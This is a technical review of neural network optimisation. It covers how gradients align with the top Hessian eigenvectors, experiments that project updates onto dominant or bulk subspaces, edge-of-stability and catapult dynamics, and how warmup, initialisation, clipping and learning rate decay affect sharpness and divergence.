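Gradients that point along the outlier directions probably don't slow learning by themselves. When networks train on small batches, most of the gradient's squared length often lies along the few outlier directions. Ghorbani and colleagues argued in 2019 that this leaves too little gradient for the flat directions. In later experiments, the loss kept falling about as fast after researchers removed the outlier component from every update. Batch noise keeps pushing the weights up the steep sides of the loss, which creates a large gradient along the outlier directions without shrinking the gradient in the flat ones.

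### Measuring gradient alignment

In symbols, gradient alignment (the share of the gradient's squared length in the dominant subspace) is

‖P∇L‖² / ‖∇L‖²

where P projects a vector onto the top k Hessian eigenvectors. In a network with 460,000 weights, a random vector would have an alignment of about 0.00002 with ten directions.

Some papers report the square root of the alignment, ‖P∇L‖/‖∇L‖, which makes the same gradient look more concentrated. On that scale, 0.95 corresponds to an alignment of 0.90, and 0.5 to an alignment of 0.25.

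### Does learning happen in the dominant subspace?

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, trained a fully connected network on MNIST, and a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They trained with SGD but measured the gradient and the Hessian on the whole training set. In all three networks, the gradient's alignment with the outlier directions started low and rose close to 1 early in training.

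The dominant subspace also changed slowly. The subspace spanned by the top ten eigenvectors after about 100 steps overlapped substantially with the one they spanned much later. The next ten eigenvectors were not stable in this way. When Gur-Ari and colleagues varied the size of the subspace, its average overlap over time stayed roughly level up to nine dimensions and fell from ten onwards, so the stable part has about one dimension per class. Individual eigenvectors sometimes rotated quickly within the stable subspace.

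*Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix* (2026) offers an explanation based on the average gradient of each class. With K classes, the differences between these class gradients and the overall gradient span nearly the same subspace as the top K − 1 Hessian eigenvectors (the dominant subspace). A small weight change alters each class gradient by that class's Hessian times the weight change. If this Hessian has little curvature outside the dominant subspace, the gradient changes almost entirely within that subspace, so the subspace hardly turns.

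To first order, a gradient step lowers the loss by η‖∇L‖². At an alignment of 0.95, the dominant component accounts for 95% of that decrease. Gur-Ari and colleagues therefore suggested that learning may happen mostly in a tiny, slowly changing subspace. To save computation, they also proposed using Newton's method, which divides each gradient component by its curvature, only in these k directions. But they did not train a network with the projected gradient, and they warned that doing so might alter the spectrum or make the subspace move.

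For a wider range of settings, they relied on a measure that takes less compute, the cosine of the angle between ∇L and H∇L. It was between 0.86 and 0.99 in networks trained with random labels, dropout or Adam, and in a regression task. A high cosine is weaker evidence than a high alignment, because the cosine is exactly 1 whenever the gradient is an eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue, even one from the bulk.

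### The starvation argument

Ghorbani and colleagues found the same concentration but drew the opposite conclusion. In a ResNet-32 without batch normalisation, the top ten Hessian eigenvectors accounted for almost all of the gradient's squared length throughout training, but they accounted for much less when batch normalisation was used.

They also examined the gradients of single batches, through the matrix

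Σ = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇Lᵢ∇Lᵢᵀ

where Lᵢ is the loss on batch i and N is the number of batches. The eigenvalues of Σ describe how the squared length of the batch gradients is spread over directions. After 9,000 steps without batch normalisation, the top few directions held almost 99% of it. These were nearly the same directions as the Hessian's outliers: about 99% of the squared length of the outlier eigenvectors lay in the outlier subspace of Σ.

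Ghorbani and colleagues concluded that most updates do little in the flat directions, because the gradient's component there is "minuscule". They argued from conditioning that much of the remaining loss lies in those directions, so training must be slow. To support this, they measured the angle between the gradient and the direction from the current weights to those at the end of training, which they treated as the optimum. The two were almost perpendicular without batch normalisation, but the gradient pointed noticeably more towards the optimum with it.

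An appendix derives the concentration from a quadratic loss. Every batch has the same Hessian, but its minimum is shifted by a random vector z with mean zero. Along eigenvector i, let eᵢ be the error and sᵢ the variance of the shift zᵢ. The update is

−ηλᵢ(eᵢ + zᵢ)

and the next error is (1 − ηλᵢ)eᵢ − ηλᵢzᵢ. After many steps, the variance Vᵢ of the error stops changing, which requires

Vᵢ = (1 − ηλᵢ)²Vᵢ + η²λᵢ²sᵢ

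and therefore Vᵢ = ηλᵢsᵢ/(2 − ηλᵢ). The current error does not depend on the new shift, so their variances add, and the update has variance

η²λᵢ²(Vᵢ + sᵢ) = 2η²λᵢ²sᵢ/(2 − ηλᵢ)

If η = c/λ₁ with c below 1, the denominator lies between 1 and 2, so the variance is c²(λᵢ/λ₁)²sᵢ, up to a factor of 2. With eigenvalues of 1000 and 1 and equal shifts, the squared updates are about a million times larger in the steep direction.

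This result depends heavily on the kind of noise. A shifted minimum adds λᵢzᵢ to the gradient, so equal shifts produce much stronger gradient noise in steep directions. If the gradient noise instead had the same variance κ² in every direction, sᵢ would be κ²/λᵢ², and the update variance would be 2η²κ²/(2 − ηλᵢ), which is almost the same for every eigenvector. The measurements of Σ suggest that real noise is strongest in the outlier directions, as in the model.

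A more serious limitation is that the formula gives the size of the updates, not the speed of learning. On average, the error in each direction still shrinks as fast as it would without noise. Ghorbani and colleagues also noted that their model gives no reason to expect alignment when there is no noise.

### Training without the outlier directions

Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD really happen in tiny subspaces?*, ran the experiment that Gur-Ari and colleagues had left for later. They trained a fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST digits, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a transformer on 1,000 sentences from SST-2, a sentiment classification task. They used squared error, batches of 50 and small constant learning rates. Once a running average of the square-root alignment passed 0.95, they continued training in three ways, where g is the mini-batch gradient:

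- SGD: w ← w − ηg
- Dominant-only: w ← w − ηPg
- Bulk-only: w ← w − η(I − P)g

They recomputed P at every step, so an outdated subspace cannot explain the results.

Dominant-only training stopped reducing the loss, and the weights stayed close to where they had been at the switch. Bulk-only training reduced the loss as well as SGD did, although it discarded most of each update, so Song and colleagues called the gradient's alignment with the outlier directions "spurious". At the switch, the convolutional network had reached only about 53% training accuracy and the transformer 69%, so these results were not an effect of the last stage of training.

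Next, they switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent at the same small learning rate, and alignment quickly dropped to almost zero. When they switched from gradient descent to SGD, it quickly returned. Yet the two methods followed nearly the same path through weight space. This is strong evidence against the starvation argument, under which training should be much slower when the gradient is concentrated in the outlier directions.

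Alignment can also arise without batch noise. With full-batch gradient descent at η = 0.1, the sharpness rose to about 2/η = 20, the edge of stability, where the weights overshoot back and forth in the steepest directions. Alignment then rose close to 1. Dominant-only updates again stopped reducing the loss, and bulk-only updates worked as well as ordinary gradient descent. Song and colleagues got the same result with sharpness-aware minimisation, which uses the gradient at a point slightly uphill from the current weights.

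With momentum, each update also includes a decaying sum of past gradients, and Adam additionally rescales the step for each weight. The update then no longer points along the current gradient. Song and colleagues therefore defined an effective learning rate for each subspace: how far the update moves the weights against the gradient's component there, divided by the length of that component. For plain gradient descent, both effective rates equal η. These are the averages over the first 1,000 full-batch steps of the transformer:

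| Optimiser | Dominant subspace | Bulk subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.0070 | 0.0828 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.0325 | 0.4672 |
| Adam with momentum | 0.0004 | 2.6639 |

Momentum of 0.9, the value they used, can multiply a steady gradient by up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while components that keep changing sign partly cancel. This fits the second row, where the bulk rate is eight times that of plain gradient descent and the dominant rate is lower. Optimisers with a higher bulk rate trained faster, but they also differ in other ways, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the projection experiments. *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization* (2026) also reports that SGD updates align most with the top eigenvectors, while Adam's alignment stays around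 0.05.

### A noisy example with two weights

A loss with only two weights, x and y, is enough to reproduce the effect of noise. Song and colleagues used

L = ½(1000x² + y²)

and two batch losses, L + 100xy and L − 100xy, which average to L. SGD picks one of them at random for each step. With η = 10⁻⁴, the updates are

x ← 0.9x ∓ 0.01y

y ← 0.9999y ∓ 0.01x

with the upper signs for the first batch loss and the lower signs for the second.

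Each step removes 10% of x and adds a random kick of size 0.01y. Since y changes slowly, the average of x² settles where

x² = 0.81x² + 0.0001y²

so x² ≈ 0.00053y², and x is typically about 0.023y in size. The gradient of L is (1000x, y). Its squared length is about 526y² in the steep direction and y² in the flat one, so about 99.8% of it lies along x.

However, progress comes from y. The random term in its update averages to zero, so y shrinks by 0.01% per step on average, as it does under full-batch gradient descent. When training switches to the full-batch method, the random terms disappear and x shrinks by 10% per step. Alignment falls to about one half after 30 steps and about 1% after 50, while y changes by only 0.5% over those 50 steps.

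The large steep component does not reduce the loss because its second-order effect cancels its first-order effect. To first order, it should lower the loss by η × 526y² ≈ 0.053y² per step, which is 526 times the contribution from y. But each step along x also raises the loss by a second-order term, ½ × 1000 times the step's squared length. The batch gradient along x is 1000x ± 100y, and its average square is about 10,526y², so this term averages ½ × 1000 × 10⁻⁸ × 10,526y² ≈ 0.053y². Gur-Ari and colleagues considered only the first-order term and stated that this requires the linear approximation to hold.

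The example also weakens the evidence from the path to the optimum. y approaches the optimum at the same speed with noise as with full-batch gradient descent, even though the cosine between the gradient and the direction away from the optimum is only about 0.07 with noise and almost exactly 1 with full-batch gradient descent once x has converged.

The example differs from the networks in one respect. Bulk-only updates freeze x at its value when the switch is made. If y equals y₀ at that point, the frozen x leaves an average loss of about 0.26y₀² that never disappears, whereas under SGD this loss shrinks along with y. But bulk-only training of the networks kept up with SGD. One possible reason is that a network's dominant subspace turns as the weights move, so bulk updates can later reduce an error that once lay inside it.

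### A small share is not a small amount

In plain SGD, how far the weights move in a flat direction depends on the size of the gradient component in that direction, not on its share of the whole gradient, so the starvation argument fails. Suppose the gradient is 23 in the steep direction and 1 in the flat one. Removing the steep component lowers the alignment from 99.8% to zero, but the flat component is still 1, and the weights still move by η in that direction. The argument would hold for an optimiser that rescaled every gradient to the same length, because a larger steep component would then shrink the step in the flat direction.

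High alignment can therefore be a symptom of bad conditioning and noise. Bad conditioning slows learning along the flat directions with or without noise, and it produces alignment when there is noise. This would also explain why batch normalisation both lowered alignment and sped up training in the 2019 experiments, since a smaller gap between the steep and flat curvatures could do both.

Other experiments support this reading. In a test reported in *BSFA* (2025), scaling the dominant component of the update after 4,000 steps of SGD hardly changed the speed of convergence, while scaling the bulk component changed it markedly. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) extends the projection experiment to local SGD, in which several machines train separate copies of a network and periodically average them. With dominant-only updates, the loss stalled or diverged. Training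 with bulk-only updates closely matched normal training and was sometimes slightly faster.

The dominant component of the gradient, which lies along the outlier directions, seems to keep the curvature down even though it does not reduce the loss. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), bulk-only training from the first step often matched or exceeded the accuracy of SGD, but it frequently diverged at larger learning rates. Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2018) had earlier tested a small convolutional network in *On the Relation Between the Sharpest Directions of DNN Loss*. When they updated the weights only along the top eigenvector, the sharpness fell but the loss rose. When they removed that direction from the updates, the loss was similar to that of SGD, but the weights moved into a sharper region.

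Jastrzębski and colleagues also provide the best evidence that moving along the outlier directions does some harm. They trained a ResNet-32 without batch normalisation, using SGD with η = 0.01, and compared this with runs that used a learning rate 100 times smaller along the sharpest directions only. After 50 epochs, validation accuracy was 69.3% with the smaller learning rate along those directions and 63.0% with ordinary SGD. When they reduced the learning rate along 20 directions, the sharpness peaked at about 8,000, compared with about 150 for SGD.

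The faster progress could occur even if the outlier directions were not slowing learning in the other directions. In the two-weight example, the noise in x accounts for about a third of the loss. Cutting the learning rate for x by a factor of 100 reduces that share to about half a percent, so the loss is lower at every step, though y shrinks no faster. In a real network, the sharper region may also have more curvature in the bulk directions, which would speed up progress along them. The gain was small compared with the effect of the overall learning rate. Plain SGD at η = 0.1 reached 84.7% after 50 epochs.

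Training might still work in some other small subspace, even though it fails in the dominant one. AliAhmad and Shukla (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of a Small Optimal Subspace for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, studied small networks trained to solve differential equations. At each step, they selected the Hessian eigenvectors with the largest shares of the gradient, whatever their eigenvalues, until the selection accounted for 95% or 99% of the gradient's squared length. On a wave equation, the selected eigenvectors came from both ends of the spectrum and were few compared with the network's 1,981 weights.

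How well this worked depended on how AliAhmad and Shukla chose the step length. With a line search, which shortens a step until it lowers the loss enough, the relative error of the solution was 0.170 with the 99% subspace and 0.158 with all directions. With a fixed learning rate, the errors were 0.307 and 0.233. In the fixed-rate runs, the loss jumped at around step 5,000. After that, the top eigenvector alone held nearly all of the gradient, so the method selected little else and made little further progress. AliAhmad and Shukla used one random seed, but their result fits the larger pattern that the size of the gradient is a poor guide to where progress is possible when the weights oscillate in a steep direction.

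### How the learning rate controls alignment

Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, worked out when alignment rises and falls for SGD on a quadratic loss with random gradient noise. Each position of the weights has a critical learning rate η*. The expected alignment falls at the next step if the learning rate η is below η* and rises if η is above it, except that alignment close enough to 1 falls at any learning rate. If η stays above η*, alignment therefore tends to settle in a narrow range, which moves towards 1 as the gap between dominant and bulk eigenvalues grows.

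Take eigenvalues of 1000 and 1 again, but with gradient noise of the same variance κ² in both directions. Let s be the squared gradient in the steep direction. Unless the flat gradient is tiny, their formula gives approximately

η* ≈ 0.002/(1 + κ²/s)

Far from the minimum, s is much larger than κ² and η* is about 0.002. With η = 10⁻⁴, alignment falls because the error along the steep direction shrinks faster than the error along the flat one. By the time s reaches κ²/19, η* has dropped to 10⁻⁴, the same as η. Noise then holds s at about that level while the gradient along the flat direction keeps shrinking, so alignment rises.

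Deng and colleagues also calculated when a projected update lowers the expected loss. For a single direction with curvature λ, the condition is

η < 2s / (λ(s + κ²))

where s is now the squared gradient in that direction. In the steep direction, with s = κ²/19, the limit is 10⁻⁴. This is exactly the learning rate in use, so dominant-only updates neither raise nor lower the loss on average. In the flat direction, the limit is close to 2 as long as the gradient is much larger than the noise. At any learning rate between the two limits, dominant-only updates raise the expected loss and bulk-only updates lower it. Near convergence, the order can reverse, because the flat gradient eventually becomes smaller than the noise. The theory therefore explains Song and colleagues' results only while the loss still has some way to fall.

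With a small learning rate and equal noise in all directions, the alignment eventually approaches the sum of the dominant eigenvalues divided by the sum of all eigenvalues. Ghorbani and colleagues measured a converged ResNet-32 without batch normalisation, where eigenvalues near zero contributed almost half of the total sum. That would suggest an alignment of roughly one half, but they measured a value close to 1. The difference is a further sign that the noise in real networks is stronger in the outlier directions.

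Simulations with 500 weights and 50 dominant directions agreed with the theory. For gaps between 5 and 500, the alignment first fell and then rose, and it ended closer to 1 when the gap was larger. But the proofs assume that the dominant directions make up a fixed share of all directions, and in real classifiers that share is tiny. For a problem with the same proportions as the simulations, equal noise and a gap of 100, the theory guarantees that a learning rate above η* raises the alignment whenever the alignment is below 0.999. With ten outliers among 460,000 weights, the same formula gives a threshold of about 0.18.

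### Filtering out the sharp directions

Recomputing the top Hessian eigenvectors at every step takes far too much computation for normal training, so *DOME* (Nicolas, Maouche and colleagues, 2026) uses only gradients to estimate which directions to remove. For each batch, it subtracts the average gradient from each example's gradient. It combines these differences with a running estimate from earlier batches to track the k directions in which gradients vary most between examples, then removes those directions from the batch gradient before the optimiser uses it. The method needs a separate gradient for every example and enough memory to store k vectors, each with one entry per weight.

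Nicolas and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a small ResNet of 78,000 weights, removing 100 directions, and on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, with a ResNet-18, removing 200. Over five random seeds, the filtered runs had slightly lower training loss and higher accuracy than the unfiltered runs at the same step. In some cases, the filtered runs' gradients, measured before filtering, were also more concentrated in the removed directions. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that concentration itself slows learning.

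The benefit was larger when they compressed the gradients, as one might do to send them between machines. They projected each gradient onto a random subspace with far fewer dimensions and then mapped it back. In this setting, a large outlier component does obscure the gradient in the flat directions, because compression adds a random error that spreads over all directions and whose squared length is proportional to that of the whole gradient. With 1,000-fold compression, the squared error is about 1,000 times the squared length of the gradient. If the steep component holds 99% of that squared length, removing it before compression makes the squared error 100 times smaller and leaves the flat component unchanged.

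On MNIST, Adam's accuracy dropped quickly as Nicolas and colleagues increased the compression, while Adam with filtering stayed much more accurate. At 1,000-fold compression, removing even ten or fewer directions helped. Accuracy kept improving until they removed about 100 directions, the square of the number of classes, and declined when they removed many more, presumably because the filter then also discarded useful parts of the gradient.

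## When do large outliers make training unstable?

Training becomes unstable when the sharpness λ₁ rises above the stability limit 2/η, but it often recovers by itself. If λ₁ is only moderately above the limit, the growing oscillations along the top eigenvector usually move the parameters to a flatter region where training is stable again. If λ₁ is far above it, the loss grows until training fails.

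### Catapults

Phunyaphibarn, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Descent with Polyak's Momentum Finds Flatter Minima via Large Catapults*, studied a case small enough to follow by hand. The network has one hidden ReLU unit and one training example, whose target is zero. As long as the weight a is positive, the loss is

L = ½a²b²

Any weights with b = 0 fit the example, and the sharpness there is a². The updates are

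a ← a(1 − ηb²)

b ← b(1 − ηa²)

Suppose η = 0.025, so the stability limit is 80, and training starts at a = 10 and b = 0.1, where the sharpness is about 100. At first, each step multiplies b by −1.5, and after eight steps the loss has climbed from 0.5 to about 135. But a large b also shrinks a, and by then a² has fallen to about 80. The swings in b then die down, the loss goes to zero, and a settles near 7.2, where the sharpness is 51.

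In 2020, Lewkowycz and colleagues described a spike in the loss together with a sudden drop in sharpness, which they called a catapult. They found it when the initial sharpness was between 2/η and 4/η. Above 4/η, training generally diverges.

Momentum makes catapults larger. Phunyaphibarn and colleagues found that, in a run of the same small network with sharpness starting just above the limit, momentum of 0.9 made the drop in sharpness about 3.9 times as large. The built-up velocity keeps *a* shrinking even after the sharpness has fallen below the limit. They also saw larger drops with momentum in fully connected networks trained on parts of CIFAR-10.

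### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

Sharpness that starts well below the limit often rises towards it during training. Cohen and colleagues trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using full-batch gradient descent and squared error. With a learning rate of 2/600, the sharpness rose through almost the whole run, an example of progressive sharpening, but didn't reach the limit of 600.

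With η = 0.01, the sharpness reached the limit of 200 partway through. The weights then began to swing along the top eigenvector, as they would on a quadratic loss. At first the swings were too small to affect the loss, which fell smoothly until it spiked after about 215 steps. On a quadratic loss, training would then have diverged, but here the sharpness stayed at or just above 200 for the rest of the run, and the loss went up and down from step to step but fell over longer periods. Cohen and colleagues called this regime the edge of stability.

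They found the same pattern in eleven small architectures, with both squared error and cross-entropy, and in a transformer trained on a small language dataset. With momentum of 0.9, the limit on a quadratic loss is 3.8/η instead of 2/η, and the sharpness in their momentum runs levelled off at the higher value. The next few eigenvalues also rose until they came close to the limit.

Sharpening is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks, and it does not always occur. With cross-entropy loss, the sharpness usually falls again at the end of training, once the network predicts the right classes with confidence. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that the sharpness rises only if it starts below the level where it would stabilise. It is less clear why the sharpness rises at all. One explanation is the opposing groups of examples described earlier.

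Staying below the stability limit can make training much slower. For a VGG network with batch normalisation on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, Cohen and colleagues approximated training with infinitely small steps and found that the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To remain stable throughout, gradient descent would need a learning rate below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With η = 0.16, far above this threshold, the network finished training in 329 steps, about 50 times faster.

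Cohen and colleagues also tested a textbook rule that resets the learning rate to 1/λ₁ at every step. The loss fell steadily, but training was much slower than with the rate fixed at the initial value of 1/λ₁, even though the fixed rate often made the loss go up.

### Self-stabilisation

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained why the sharpness stops at the limit instead of rising until training diverges. Their argument needs one more term than the quadratic approximation has. Take a point where the sharpness is exactly 2/η, and let x be the distance the weights have since moved along the top eigenvector q. Let y be the amount by which the sharpness now exceeds 2/η. A gradient step multiplies x by 1 − η(2/η + y), so

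x ← −(1 + ηy)x

The swings grow while y is positive and shrink while it is negative.

To see what the swings do to the sharpness, expand the gradient around the starting point, including the third derivatives of the loss:

∇L(w + xq) ≈ ∇L(w) + λ₁xq + ½x²∇λ₁

The last term contains ∇λ₁, the direction in which the sharpness increases fastest, because the third derivative of the loss taken twice along q equals the gradient of λ₁. At a distance x up the side of a valley, the loss includes a term ½λ₁x², and moving to where the valley is less steep lowers it. The term λ₁xq changes sign with every swing and mostly cancels out, but the last term depends on x², so it pushes the parameters in the same direction on both sides of the valley.

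In the two-weight example, the sharpness is a² and its derivative with respect to a is 2a. The formula gives ½b² × 2a = ab², which equals the slope of the loss with respect to a.

Gradient descent subtracts η times the gradient, so the sharpness changes by

y ← y + η(α − ½βx²)

where α = −∇L·∇λ₁ is the rate of progressive sharpening and β = ‖∇λ₁‖². While x is small, the sharpness rises by ηα per step. Once it passes the limit, x grows. When x² exceeds 2α/β, the sharpness starts to fall, and it continues to fall until it is below the limit and the swings die down. Then the cycle begins again.

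For example, let η = 0.02 and α = 1, and suppose x is a thousandth of its balance value √(2α/β) when the sharpness passes 2/η = 100. The sharpness climbs to about 103.6 in just under 200 steps. The swings in x then grow to about four times the balance value and push the sharpness down to about 96.4. A catapult is one round of this cycle without the slow initial rise in sharpness.

Despite the swings, training continues in all the other directions. Damian and colleagues showed that the weights stay close to the path they would follow if training lowered the loss without ever letting the sharpness exceed 2/η. The learning rate therefore acts as a cap on λ₁.

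The proof assumes that α is positive and that only the largest eigenvalue is near the limit. The second assumption fails late in Cohen and colleagues' training runs, when several eigenvalues reach the limit. Damian and colleagues left that case for later work.

The final sharpness often lies just below the limit of 2/η, although the two-weight example ended at 51 with a limit of 80. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, found that depth affects how close to the limit training ends. For a chain of four weights with the loss ½(1 − xyzw)², they proved that gradient descent from a wide range of starting points ends with a sharpness between 2/η − 6.7η and 2/η. Models with only two layers can end much further below the limit. The theorem requires a tiny learning rate, but many of their simulations with η = 0.2 also ended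 within 0.1 of the limit of 10.

### Which runs diverge?

Gilmer and colleagues tested the role of λ₁ in settings closer to normal practice than full-batch training of small networks. They used larger networks trained with mini-batches and momentum, including Wide ResNets and DenseNets on CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and six-layer transformers for language modelling and translation. For each network, they varied the learning rate, the initial weights, the normalisation and the length of warmup, a phase in which the learning rate rises gradually from zero. They measured λ₁ at the start and during training.

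Training succeeded only when the network entered a region where λ₁ was at or below roughly 2/η. Runs that diverged were outside this region shortly before diverging. Some networks started with λ₁ above this limit and still trained successfully after a brief unstable phase, but divergence was more likely the higher λ₁ was at the start.

The 2/η boundary is approximate here because momentum of 0.9 would nearly double the full-batch limit, while batch noise can lower it, as the next section explains. High sharpness just before divergence is not enough to establish that sharpness caused the failure, since a run that is already failing may move into steeper regions. Better evidence comes from runs in which Gilmer and colleagues lowered λ₁ and the same network then trained successfully.

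The starting value of λ₁ often did not predict whether training would be stable. Several models, including transformers with layer normalisation and a Wide ResNet with specially chosen initial weights, started below the limit but diverged after λ₁ rose rapidly in the first steps. In one run, λ₁ crossed the limit and training failed at around step 90.

Some DenseNets with batch normalisation started sharper than those without it and diverged at lower learning rates. With warmup, however, the normalised networks could train at rates above 0.1, where the unnormalised ones diverged with or without warmup. Batch normalisation therefore helped keep DenseNets stable, but not by making the loss flatter at the start.

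### Warmup, initialisation and clipping

Gilmer and colleagues' clearest example is a Wide ResNet without batch normalisation, trained with a peak learning rate of 0.1. Without warmup, it diverged within three steps. When the learning rate rose to 0.1 over 1,000 steps, the sharpness fell along with the limit 2/η, and training succeeded. According to the self-stabilisation account, each small increase in η puts λ₁ slightly above the limit and causes a small correction, but a sudden jump to the full rate can cause swings too large to recover from.

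Better initial weights can have the same effect as warmup. MetaInit, which adjusts the weights before training, put the Wide ResNet in a flat region, and the network trained at a learning rate of 0.1 without warmup. Its sharpness then rose until it fluctuated around the stability limit. GradInit, a similar method, also lowered the initial sharpness of a DenseNet, but after a few steps the sharpness was nearly the same as in a run with warmup and gradient clipping.

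The final accuracies were close as well:

| Network | Warmup | Special initialisation |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 97.2% | 97.1% (MetaInit) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.0% (MetaInit), 76.2% (GradInit) |

Neither network had batch normalisation. Warmup alone was not enough for a transformer without layer normalisation, whose initial gradient norm was about 10²⁰. It trained stably only after Gilmer and colleagues also divided its initial weights by four.

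Gradient clipping shortens any update whose gradient is longer than a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 5 and the gradient has length 50, clipping divides the effective learning rate by ten, which raises the stability limit tenfold for that step. Gradients are long when the weights swing in a steep direction, so clipping takes effect mostly when it is needed. A threshold that is too low slows the whole run. An earlier comparison used a threshold of 1 for a DenseNet whose gradients typically had length 5, and reported 93.97% accuracy with clipping and 94.85% with GradInit. Gilmer and colleagues reached 94.65% with a clipping threshold of 6.

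Kalra and Barkeshli (2024), in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, distinguished two cases by allowing α in the self-stabilisation equations to be negative. Networks with large initial outputs, such as ordinary ResNets, tend to become flatter early in training whatever the schedule. A slow warmup gives them time to flatten, so they may go through few catapults or none. Networks with small initial outputs gain less from warmup because they start in flat regions. They tend to become sharper during warmup while the limit falls, and once their sharpness meets the limit, they go through a series of small catapults.

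In experiments with fully connected networks, ResNets and transformers, Kalra and Barkeshli found that warmup helps almost entirely by allowing higher peak learning rates. For a given peak rate, a longer warmup added little. They also found that much of a typical warmup is wasted. If the initial sharpness is 100, nothing becomes unstable until the learning rate passes 0.02, so a warmup from 0 to 0.2 over 1,000 steps would spend its first 100 steps below that point. They proposed finding this critical rate at the outset, by testing which learning rates raise the loss, and starting the warmup there.

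Kalra and Barkeshli found that standard transformers are among the networks that start training in flat regions of the loss landscape. But *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) tracked the top Hessian eigenvalues of language models and found that the models move from sharp to flatter regions early in training. The two results may be compatible, since a rising learning rate can itself reduce sharpness.

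### When is training slow rather than unstable?

Instability depends on λ₁ and the learning rate, whereas slowness depends on how large λ₁ is compared with the other eigenvalues. Ghorbani and colleagues linked the two in 2019, arguing that large outliers slow training by forcing the learning rate down. But the edge of stability weakens this argument, because the sharpness adapts to the learning rate. At η = 0.16, the stability limit for Cohen and colleagues' VGG is 12.5, so the network never reaches the sharpness of 2,227.6 that it would develop with a very small learning rate. A large λ₁ late in training may therefore mean only that the learning rate was low, and does not show that a higher one would have failed.

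The argument is stronger for the start of training, before the sharpness has adapted. Gilmer and colleagues trained Wide ResNets with batches of 16 to 4,096 images and counted the steps needed to reach 85% validation accuracy. With batch normalisation, which kept λ₁ low, the best learning rate and the training speed both grew almost in proportion to the batch size. The sharpest network had no batch normalisation and initial weights 1.5 times the normal size. Its best learning rate stayed at about 0.003 whatever the batch size, and larger batches hardly sped up training. That rate was almost always the highest at which training did not diverge, so instability did slow this network down. Gilmer and colleagues suggest using this as a test, because a best learning rate right at the edge of divergence probably means that λ₁ is holding training back.

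Low sharpness doesn't guarantee fast training either. In *Flatland*, Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026) looked for the largest steps with which gradient descent still converges. Their method doubles or halves the step length until the new loss is close to a reference value based on earlier losses, so the loss can sometimes rise. On subsets of 5,000 images, ηλ₁ was above 2 from the start and for much of training.

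In some runs, these large steps led to regions that were too flat. With squared error averaged over K outputs, the second derivative with respect to each bias in the last layer is always 2/K, so the sharpness cannot fall below this value. A convolutional network on 26 classes of letters and a ResNet-34 on ten classes of digits both reached this lower limit within about 100 steps, and then did no better than random guessing. In at least one layer of each network, more than 95% of the units had outputs close to zero, and the layers before the last received almost no gradient.

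At these points, the K largest eigenvalues all equalled 2/K. The outlier ratio ζ was therefore 1, the lowest possible value, but training had almost stopped. Galli and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the step length η below K. The stability limit 2/η then stays above 2/K, so the steps no longer force the sharpness down to its minimum. With this cap, several runs that had been stuck reached a low loss.

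### Does sharpness rise when the learning rate falls?

If the learning rate caps the sharpness, lowering the rate should let the sharpness rise. Cohen and colleagues saw this when they trained a network to the edge of stability with η = 2/200 and then cut the rate to 2/300. The sharpness began to rise at once and stopped near the new limit of 300. They repeated the experiment on other architectures.

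Ghorbani and colleagues found the opposite in 2019. When the learning rate of their ResNet-32 dropped tenfold at step 40,000, the large eigenvalues shrank substantially, and there were fewer eigenvalues at every size except very close to zero. They called this "extremely surprising", because an earlier hypothesis linked low learning rates to sharper minima. The spectrum was stable before and after the drop, so the change was not temporary.

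Recent measurements on language models mostly agree with Cohen and colleagues. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) estimated the sharpness of five language models at successive points in training. Two of them, Apertus 8B and SmolLM 3B, had a constant learning rate for most of training and a decay at the end. Their estimated sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply once the decay began.

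Rofin and colleagues wanted to explain catastrophic overtraining, in which longer training makes a model forget more of its general abilities when developers fine-tune it on a new task. In SmolLM, this forgetting increased suddenly when the learning rate began to fall and the sharpness began to rise. The researchers concluded that learning rate decay, and not just the amount of training, makes models more fragile. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) supports this conclusion, since higher learning rates and a shorter decay phase reduced forgetting.

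The evidence that decay causes the rise is weaker for language models. Computing λ₁ for models of this size took too much computation, so Rofin and colleagues made tiny random changes to the weights and measured how much the predictions changed. For small changes, this measure is proportional to the trace of the Gauss–Newton matrix, so it reflects the total curvature and not just the largest outlier. In a model with 14 million weights, however, it followed λ₁ closely.

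They also tested this directly by training two copies of a late SmolLM checkpoint for 2,000 steps, one at a constant learning rate and the other with the rate decaying to zero over the last 1,000 steps. The estimated sharpness did not rise in either copy and, if anything, fell slightly. They suspect that the run was too short or that the change of training data disturbed it, and they do not claim to have proved causation.

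Other studies provide some of the missing evidence. *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (2026) estimated λ₁ itself during the decay phase and found that it tended to rise in both a language model and a convolutional network. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) found that the version of sharpness relevant to Adam rose in small language models trained with that optimiser.

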